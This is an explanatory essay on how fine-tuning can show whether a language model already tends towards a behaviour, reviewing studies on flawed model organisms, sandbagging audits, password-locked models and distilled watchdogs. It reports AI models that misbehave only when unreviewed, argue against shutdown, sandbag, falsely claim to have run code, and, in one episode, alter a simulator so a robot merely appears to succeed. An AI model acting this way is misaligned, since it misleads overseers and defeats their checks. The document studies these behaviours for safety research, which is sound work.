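Kane and colleagues first tried this on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known flaw. They made five from Qwen3-8B. The flaws were agreeing with faulty reasoning, leaving out obvious safety warnings, stopping partway through a task, arguing against being shut down, and recommending harmful quick fixes. Each flaw appeared only when the instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. Each organism had a control model that was trained on the same prompts but learned to answer well every time.

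Kane and colleagues could not tell the organisms from their controls by ordinary questioning. They tried ten ways of getting a model to reveal its flaw, such as writing the start of a confession for it to continue, but the controls "confessed" about as often as the organisms. They then trained 5 per cent of the parameters on 450 examples of the flaw, with no mention of review. In all five pairs, the organism took up the behaviour more strongly than its control.

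They also trained each organism on examples of all five flaws. Four of the five reached nearly full strength on their own flaw at 5 per cent of parameters, but not on the others. The fifth already tended to stop partway through tasks, but neither it nor the other four learned that behaviour well in this test. At a given setting, the method can therefore miss a tendency that a model already has.

A further test used seven models from AuditBench, a collection that another team built. The method separated all seven from the ordinary Qwen3-14B, even though the training examples were related to each model's flaw but did not match it exactly. The separation was clearest at 10 to 20 per cent of an adapter's parameters. Kane and colleagues had screened 13 models and kept the seven that showed their flaw clearly, so the test gives little evidence about subtler flaws.

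Some tests used models that nobody had deliberately given a flaw. Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress when it keeps failing at a puzzle. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code it has not run. Another team's automated search had found prompts that made Qwen do this, but roughly a million attempts found none that made it lash out at a user, and roughly 920,000 found none that made it recommend hard drugs. The table gives R when training could change 5 per cent of the numbers in an adapter, which is a far smaller share of the whole model.

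| Model | Behaviour | Known tendency | R at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Claims to have run code | yes | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Lashes out in anger | no | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Recommends hard drugs | no | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Expresses distress | yes | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Answers English questions in Greek | no | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Mentions birds constantly | no | 0.00 |

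Before training, Qwen scored at most 1 out of 100 on all three of its behaviours, so the difference wasn't visible in its ordinary answers. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its false claims about code runs from 0.50 to 0.78. Gemma already scored 15 for distress, which inflates its ratio a little, but the ratio is still about 0.83 after subtracting the starting score.

The difference in Qwen may not come entirely from its tendencies. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the examples of false claims about code, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the examples of the other two behaviours, so one set may have been closer to Qwen's own style. Developers also train models hard not to abuse users or promote drugs, so a small update may have more training to overcome for those behaviours than for false claims about code.

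Gemma's Greek answers matter most for the argument about watchdogs. Gemma can write Greek when a user asks for it, just as the company's main model can write tests, but training 5 per cent of the adapter did nothing to make it answer in Greek unasked. A model that readily does something when asked can still be hard to train to do it unprompted. If a small change to the weights were enough to instil testing, that would be evidence that the starting model already tended to test, beyond being able to do so when asked.

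### Why training too much hides the difference

When all the parameters can change, 100 steps are usually enough to teach a model a behaviour whether or not it already tended towards it, so the flawed model and its control end up with similar scores. If too few can change, neither model learns anything. The scores differ only when the fraction of trainable parameters is somewhere in between, and the right fraction varies. In Qwen, anger first appeared with 10 per cent of the adapter's parameters trainable (R = 0.24), and advice to take hard drugs with 15 per cent (R = 0.11).

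The same reasoning applies to the company's distillation. In the earlier example, its success raised the probability of prior capacity from 50 per cent to only about 51 per cent. Suppose instead that the company trained a small fraction of the parameters, and that this would work in 80 per cent of cases where the model had a prior tendency and 10 per cent of cases where it did not. Success would then raise the probability of a prior tendency from 50 per cent to about 89 per cent.

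Those figures are invented, and nobody can yet replace them with real ones. Kane and colleagues did not establish how often their method gives a false alarm or misses a tendency. An auditor also needs examples of the behaviour, so they have to know what to look for.

### Models with a known answer

Researchers can check a test for prior capacity by running it on models in which they have hidden a capacity. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance by fine-tuning without the password.

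They distinguish exhibiting a capability (producing good answers on a task) from possessing it (exhibiting it under some reasonable prompt). A reasonable prompt can't supply the capability itself. An instruction to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that contains a French–English dictionary is not. The question "has this been tested?" meets this standard for the skill of writing tests, since it contains no tests. It less clearly meets the standard for the skill of noticing that a test is due.

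A single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a whole written answer gives the model more information than a single choice, which is another reason to measure the training in bits rather than examples. When the demonstrations were often wrong, or the model couldn't imitate them well, performance stayed lower no matter how many there were.

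*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports similar speed but a less encouraging result for detection. One team of researchers built models that sandbagged, meaning they deliberately performed below their ability, and another team had to work out which of five models were doing so. A single correct demonstration on the right kind of task fully restored the performance of every sandbagging model. Yet the second team classified only one of the five models correctly at first, and two when they could train the models. A large improvement after training was a somewhat useful sign of hidden capacity, but it was prone to false alarms.

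Hidden capacities can also resist every method researchers try except training. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) hid capacities with circuit-breaking, which disrupts the internal activity behind a behaviour and makes the capacity harder to recover than a password alone does. Prompts could still bring out the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, although adding directions to the activations could not. On programming, only fine-tuning worked. These models had the programming capacity even though no prompt the researchers tried brought it out, so the need for training doesn't by itself show that a model lacked a capacity.

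How far this helps the defender depends on why the company's model failed to test its code. A locked model could already perform well before researchers trained it to withhold that performance. The company's model may never have had a link between finished code and tests, so there may have been nothing to unlock. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* raises the same concern about these experiments in general, because a model that underperforms for natural reasons may respond to training differently from one built to underperform.

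### What speed and failure can show

Like quick fine-tuning, a low EDL does not by itself show that the model already had the capacity for a behaviour, because a simple behaviour takes little training even when it is new to the model. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to compare the behaviour with an equally simple one towards which the model has no tendency.

Slow learning, or none at all, is also hard to interpret. Redwood Research lists ordinary reasons why training may fail to bring out a capacity. There may be too few demonstrations, or they may show how a person would do the task when the model does better by a different method. The model might also have picked up the skill as a by-product of other training, in a form that fine-tuning on examples can't easily reach.

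The same post gives a reason to expect quick results in a case like the company's. If the situations where a model performs well and badly differ only slightly, a few examples might be enough to close the gap, because little information separates the two. The company's original and edited sessions differ by a four-word question at each report. The post presents this only as a plausible guess about how training works. Gemma was slow to start answering in Greek, which counts against the guess because an instruction to answer in Greek is also only a few words long.

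### An experiment on a distilled watchdog

None of these studies tested behaviour that developers had distilled from a watchdog. Researchers could do so with modest effort by combining the studies' methods, since calculating EDL requires only the losses from the first pass through the training data and the finished model's loss on new examples.

The watchdog should be the minimal one assumed in the defender's case, a copy of the main model with no tools or reference solutions. The researchers would first run the sampling test on the main model to see how often it already tests its code. They would then distil its sessions with the watchdog, as the company did, but would also check the written reasoning for replies to the watchdog.

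The measurement means little without comparisons, so the experiment needs four training runs:

| Model | Behaviour in the training data | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Testing finished code | Measures the behaviour in dispute |
| Starting model | An arbitrary habit, such as renaming the log file after the day of the week | Shows the cost of a simple habit with no prior tendency |
| Starting model, locked to test only after a password | Testing finished code | Shows the cost when the behaviour is certainly there |
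| Similar model, pre-trained without any software tests | Testing finished code | Shows the cost when the skill is absent |

The arbitrary habit should come at the same moment as the test and take a similar number of tokens. The main model should write those sessions too, with an instruction that the researchers later remove, so that both sets of examples are equally close to its style. All four runs need the same learning rate, number of examples and adapter, and each needs several repetitions with the examples in different orders. Pre-training a model without software tests is expensive, but a small model would be enough if the starting model were equally small. An older model that writes useless tests even when asked would be cheaper, though it would differ from the starting model in many other ways.

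The researchers should calculate EDL separately for the choice to test and for the content of the tests. The main model wrote the tests, so it should predict their content well from the start, and its EDL for content should be close to zero. The EDL for content should be large for the model that has never seen a software test. If it were also large for the starting model, the defender would be wrong even about the skill of writing tests.

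The EDL for the choice is harder to predict. An arbitrary habit would probably start out rarer than testing, which raises its EDL however quickly the model learns. So the researchers should also compare how many examples it takes to bring each behaviour from the same starting loss, say 5 bits, to the same final rate. They could also run Kane and colleagues' test, repeating the runs with 1, 5, 10, 25 and 100 per cent of the adapter's parameters, to see whether the two methods agree.

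If the starting model needed about as few bits as the locked copy to learn to test, that would strongly support the defender's account, because the locked copy already had the behaviour before training. If learning to test took as many bits as learning to rename the log file, the training probably supplied the link between finished code and tests, even if that took only a few dozen bits. A number between the two would fit the view that capacity comes in degrees, and would measure the degree in a way other researchers could check.

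## Whether the model acts without being told

The software company's main model wrote good tests when asked, but after several hundred steps of other work it did not recognise that a test was due. If recognising when to test is part of the ability to test code, the starting model lacked part of that ability. If it is only a habit, training changed how often the model used an ability it already had.

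In one recent experiment, researchers followed nearly the same procedure as the company, but as a check they also gave the model the same instruction before and after training and compared what it did.

### A model trained on its own teamwork

In *Recursive Self-Improvement Through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on work it had done as a team of copies. One copy, the orchestrator, divides a research project and hands the parts to other copies, the workers. A written plan called a workflow lists the workers, what each must do and report back, and the order in which they run.

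The same model plays every role in finding a good workflow:

1. As orchestrator and workers, it carries out the project under the current workflow.
2. As evaluator, it compares the result with the best one so far and gives its reasons.
3. As designer, it reads those reasons and writes a new workflow.

After several rounds, the program keeps the workflow whose result the evaluator preferred. It runs that workflow 18 times, the evaluator ranks the results, and the top 15 transcripts become training data. The researchers then remove the workflow and the general rules for running a team from the orchestrator's prompt, and fine-tune the model on what remains. The trained model can go through the cycle again.

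GPT-5.5 wrote the 12 projects, four each in finance, pharmacy and robotics. One asks for a trading strategy based on economic news, with code, charts and a research report. Lee and colleagues set aside three projects for testing and dropped another because no workflow improved on its reference result. The other eight produced 120 transcripts, or 119 after removing one that had stopped early. Though few, these transcripts are long, and gave the model 17.2 million tokens to learn to predict.

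GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the finished work. On the three test projects, with no workflow in the prompt, they preferred the trained model's work to the starting model's in 53.9 per cent of judgments after one cycle and 69.9 per cent after two. The trained model's results on public benchmarks were less impressive.

| Benchmark | Starting model | After one cycle | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
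| ScienceAgentBench (tasks solved) | 28.8% | 30.4% | 31.7% |
| MLR-Bench (score out of 10) | 1.58 | 1.80 | 2.40 |
| AstaBench (share of checklist met) | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.067 |
| DSBench (normalised score) | 0.473 | 0.465 | 0.482 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks passed) | 37.5% | 35.3% | 35.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (tasks passed) | 62.6% | 61.8% | 61.1% |

Scores fell on the last two benchmarks, which test general programming, but the drops are small and could be chance. The largest gain, on MLR-Bench, came from finishing more often. The starting model delivered 31 of 60 research papers and the twice-trained model delivered 50, with missing papers scored as zero. Among delivered papers, the average score fell from 3.07 to 2.88. The pattern was the same on AstaBench. Lee and colleagues also report 1.2 to 1.6 times more score per output token on the four research benchmarks, but on DSBench nearly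 all of that gain must come from shorter output, because the score hardly changed.

### What the starting model did when told

Lee and colleagues then searched the session records for signs of teamwork. Each model had worked on each of 11 projects ten times, for 110 episodes. The prompt described only the project in some runs, and in others added a general instruction to organise a team but no project-specific workflow. The table shows how many of the 110 episodes contained each behaviour.

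| Model and prompt | Delegated work | Worker read another worker's code | Worker revised another worker's code | Orchestrator edited a worker's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, project only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After one cycle, project only | 48 | 42 | 10 | 14 |
| After two cycles, project only | 87 | 83 | 39 | 12 |
| Starting model, told to delegate | 110 | 103 | 40 | 32 |
| After one cycle, told to delegate | 110 | 106 | 56 | 13 |

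Lee and colleagues conclude that the starting model could already coordinate a team, and that training made it do so unprompted more often. The starting model delegated without an instruction in only one of 110 episodes, but it carried out the complete behaviour in that episode, which supports their conclusion. It set up six workers, and when their program failed because of mismatched columns in a data file, it had the fault repaired. Training raised the odds of delegation from 1:109 to 48:62, a factor of about 84, or 6.4 bits. That factor is rough because the starting rate is estimated from a single success, and the true rate could be anywhere between about 0.02 and 5 per cent.

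The quality of the work follows the same pattern. Across all 11 projects, the once-trained model won 62.4 per cent of the judgments when neither model had an instruction, but only 53.5 per cent when both did. With 110 pairs of results, 53.5 per cent could easily be due to chance. Most of the trained model's lead therefore seems to disappear once somebody tells the starting model to delegate. The two percentages come from different samples of the starting model's work, so the size of the drop is approximate.

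However, the comparison under the same instruction covers only the once-trained model. The twice-trained model delegated in 87 episodes and did much better on the test projects, but the audit includes no run of it with the instruction. The evidence that training mainly changed how often the model delegated is therefore limited to the first cycle.

The instruction was also detailed, telling the model to choose three to six specialist roles and giving six rules for managing them. A worker should start only when its inputs exist, its assignment must contain everything it needs to know, and the orchestrator must check each result. If a check fails, the orchestrator must send the work back with a narrower assignment rather than fix it itself. The starting model showed that it could follow a page of management advice, but a short cue such as "divide this among several workers" would be a fairer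 test of whether it already knew how to manage a team.

Under the same instruction, however, the number of episodes in which one worker revised another's code rose from 40 to 56, and the number in which the orchestrator edited a worker's code fell from 32 to 13. The last rule forbids the orchestrator's edits, so the trained model seems to have followed it better. If the episodes were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about 3 per cent of the time for revisions and less than 0.2 per cent of the time for edits. The true figures are somewhat higher, because the episodes come from only 11 projects. Half of the transcripts that Lee and colleagues checked contained revisions, so the model had plenty of examples to learn from.

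More revision does not always improve the work, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. In one episode, a simulated robot failed to push objects and pull levers. The trained model asked a worker to revise the simulator, and the worker changed it so that the objects moved straight towards their goals. The robot then appeared to succeed, and the outside judges preferred this result to the starting model's in five of six judgments.

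### Two readings of the audit

Someone who thinks the model already had the capacity for this behaviour can argue that training changed only what prompts the model to use it. The starting model delegated in all 110 episodes where it was told to, and in 103 of them at least one worker read code that another had written. A pianist can play even if she only plays when a guest asks. On this view, the extra revisions are a small improvement to an existing skill, and nearly all of the increase from 1 episode to 48 is a change in when the model uses that skill.

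Critics reply that a worker who needs a reminder every time lacks something employers pay for. A lifeguard who swims well but doesn't notice that somebody is drowning can't do the job. People can succeed or fail at noticing, and they get better at it with practice, so there is as much reason to call it a capacity as there is to call swimming one.

Lee and colleagues' other results also suggest that the trigger is not a full explanation. The trained model became better at tasks that its prompt always told it to do. As evaluator, it agreed with the outside judges 91 per cent of the time after one cycle, up from 73 per cent. The workflows it helped to design also improved. When the starting model carried out both sets, the ones from the trained model's search won 64 per cent of the comparisons. A change in when the model acts cannot explain these gains, because both models were told to act.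 The training data contained no examples of evaluating or designing, so some of what the model learned about teamwork must have carried over to these tasks.

The pianist and the lifeguard differ in a way that researchers can measure. The pianist only needs to be more willing to play, while the lifeguard needs to tell a drowning swimmer from one who is waving. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory. Let H be the share of cases in which somebody acts when action is due, and F the share in which they act when it is not. Their ability to tell the cases apart is

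d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Greater willingness raises H and F together and leaves d′ unchanged. The table applies this to invented figures for a model that rarely tests its code.

| Model | Tests when a test is due | Tests when it is pointless | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 0.4% | 1 |
| After training, more willing only | 80% | 44% | 1 |
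| After training, better at telling the cases apart | 80% | 1.5% | 3 |

Counting only the sessions where a test was due would give the same rise, from 5 to 80 per cent, for both trained models. The audit by Lee and colleagues has this limitation. All 11 projects were large enough for dividing the work to make sense, so the rise from 1 to 48 shows that the model became more willing to delegate, but not whether it learned when delegation is worthwhile.

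The software company could settle the matter by adding jobs where a test is pointless, such as correcting a spelling mistake in a comment. It should also compare the distilled model with the starting model under a standing instruction to test before reporting. If the distilled model runs as many pointless tests as the instructed one, training has only built in the instruction. *Skill Roulette* (2026) sets out a similar design for skills, which are packages of instructions that a coding model can open when a task needs them. It uses four levels of pressure, from no instruction to an order to open a named skill, and repeats each with the right skill missing, so that useful and mistaken uses can be counted separately.

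### Separating how from when inside a model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to control when a base model used reasoning skills without teaching it those skills. They paired base models with reasoning models trained from them, and sorted the sentences in the reasoning models' working into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or going back to try another route. For each kind, they trained a direction to add to the base model's activations. The base model then wrote the answer while the reasoning model processed the same text. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, they used the reasoning model's activations to choose which direction to add.

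The reasoning model thus served as a watchdog that determined when to steer the base model and towards what kind of step, but wrote none of the text. With four reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, this method closed about 76 per cent of the gap between base model and reasoning model. The largest base model improved from 69.5 to 95.5 per cent on school mathematics, close to the reasoning model's 97.2, although only about 12 per cent of the tokens were steered. On harder mathematics, the two larger base models closed roughly half of the gap.

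Much of this gain depended on timing. When the researchers added the directions at random positions, the largest model closed about 28 per cent of the gap, down from about 77 per cent, and a smaller model did worse than with no steering.

The method worked badly for four reasoning models that had learned from DeepSeek's R1. Their figures average about 8 per cent. Venhoff and colleagues give 11, which matches the average when a fifth model with mixed training is included. They infer that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already has, and that distillation from another model teaches it new steps, though they accept that the low figure may reflect a weakness of their method. The software company's case is closer to the models trained with reinforcement learning in one respect, because the training text came from its own model.

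The result supports the defender more on how a model carries out a step than on when it does so. The base models could carry out most of the steps, though the researchers trained the directions to predict the reasoning model's words, so the directions may hold some of its skill. But the timing came from a complete, separately trained model that read every token. Knowing when to abandon a line of proof can require seeing that it has gone wrong, which may be harder than starting another. The link between finished code and a test is simple by comparison, so evidence that it takes only a few bits would be weak evidence about timing in general.

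A model can also contain information about timing without acting on it. *The Router Within* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) left Qwen3-32B's weights fixed and trained two small maps, with 7.9 million parameters in total, to match the model's activations on a task with its activations on each available skill. The program then asked the model whether each of the best matches would provide what the task needed, and combined its answers with the other scores. With this help, Qwen opened the right skill more often than models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters did in OpenAI's Codex, though the surrounding software differed too. Qwen's activations evidently contain much of the information it needs to choose a skill, but extracting it took 51,104 training examples, and the program still had to ask Qwen about the best matches.

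*Skill-Use* (2026), the benchmark behind that comparison, tested models that saw only a skill's name, location and one-line description against models that saw its full text from the start. Here too, the difficulty lay in recognising that the skill was relevant. The full text mainly helped with that, and once models had chosen the skill, they followed its rules about equally well either way.

### Instructions that do not fit every problem

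A watchdog that gives the right reminder at the right moment has already judged for the model which reminder it needs and when. Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2026), in *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*, removed most of that help by using the same five instructions for every mathematics problem, whether or not they suited it. One instruction was to look for symmetry in the problem.

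During training, the model made eight attempts at each problem, five with one instruction each and three with none. Reinforcement learning rewarded right answers, while distillation trained the model to write the correct answers with no instruction in the prompt. The trained model wasn't told which strategy suited a new problem, so it had to learn that from which attempts had succeeded. The table gives the average share of right answers on five tests, all run without instructions and with a limit of about 4,000 tokens.

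| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 28.0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 24.4% | 36.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with instructions | 24.8% | 35.8% |
| The same, plus distillation of correct answers | 25.6% | 34.5% |

For the smaller model, the full method beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 1.2 points, or 5 per cent of its score, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.6 to 1.6 points. The part of that gain that came from distillation could be due to chance. In a single run without the filter for correct answers, the score was 12.9 per cent lower than with ordinary training. An instruction that doesn't fit can produce bad work, and without the filter, distillation copies it as readily as good work.

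The larger model did not benefit. Dilkes and colleagues attribute this to the instructions' effect before any training. Over 256 attempts at each of 120 competition problems, the instructions raised the share that the smaller starting model solved at least once from 51.2 to 54.4 per cent, about four more problems, but lowered the larger model's share from 63.3 to 55.8 per cent. Distilling a prompt does little if the prompt doesn't help the model solve problems it otherwise couldn't. However, the token limit cut off 21.6 per cent of the larger starting model's answers, which may have hidden a benefit.

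Even the smaller model seems to have still needed a prompt suggesting the strategy to reach some solutions. After training, it solved 47.5 per cent of the competition problems within 256 attempts without instructions and 50.8 per cent with them, although its success rate on a single attempt was the same in both cases. The difference is again about four problems, so this is only weak evidence.

### Acting when there is no need

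Training a model to act unprompted can make it act too often. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) tracked Qwen2.5-7B during reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers to mathematics problems. The average number of tool-use turns rose from 2.2 to 6.8. The trained models consistently made more calls than the researchers estimated a correct answer could reasonably need. Such a reward does not discourage unnecessary calls because it does not penalize them.

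*Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) describes a more extreme case in a very small model (600 million parameters). After fine-tuning on a mixture that included 2,801 examples about tools, the model called a tool on 70 of 72 prompts that needed none. Before fine-tuning, it answered 35 per cent of one set of 48 such prompts without a call; afterwards, it answered none of them that way. This was a single training run, and larger models may learn more easily when a tool is needed. But the same training could have looked successful on a test that included only prompts where a tool was useful.

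Instructions have the same weakness. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), models with tools made between 2,100 and 4,400 calls on 2,250 tasks, including simple ones they could have solved directly. Telling them to use tools "only if necessary" changed almost nothing. Stronger discouragement reduced the calls, including on hard tasks where the models needed them. In signal detection terms, these prompts changed how willing the models were to act but did little to help them tell when a tool was needed. A student model distilled from sessions run under such a prompt will probably have the same fault.

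### Acting on unfamiliar tasks

A model that has learned when a behaviour is due should also show it on tasks unlike those in its training. *Harness-Zero* (2026) reports high rates on new tasks of a familiar kind. The researchers distilled the effects of a scaffold with added tools, memory and automatic checks into a model. They looked for tasks where the starting model showed a behaviour only inside that scaffold. On spreadsheet tasks, the distilled model stopped after delivering the file in 21 of 28 such cases and avoided repeating failed calls in 22 of 31. Across the listed behaviours, the rate ranged from 71 to 100 per cent.

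The starting model's rate on those cases is zero because the researchers chose cases where it hadn't shown the behaviour. A model that shows a behaviour half the time will fail to show it in some cases by chance, and would show it in many of those same cases on a second run. Running the starting model again on the chosen cases would show how much of the 71 to 100 per cent is due to distillation.

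A behaviour can also transfer to a new task without the skill that makes it useful. Sprague and colleagues' model, which checked its answers on number puzzles, also checked them on multiplication, but there it often failed to recognise when they were correct.

The teamwork that Lee and colleagues trained did not carry over to MLR-Bench, which asks for machine-learning research much like the projects in the models' training. Both trained models could delegate there, but neither they nor the starting model did so in any of the 180 runs. As Lee and colleagues note, delegation therefore can't explain the higher scores on MLR-Bench.

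One explanation is that the models learned to recognise a type of prompt. The private projects came from one source, and the examples that Lee and colleagues print all list required files and end with the same paragraph about tools and log-keeping. Training may have turned that format into a cue for delegation, so the models would delegate on the three test projects but not on MLR-Bench. Training on the software company's sessions carries the same risk. If every transcript comes from web programming, the distilled model may test a payment page without being asked but still report spreadsheet totals it hasn't checked.
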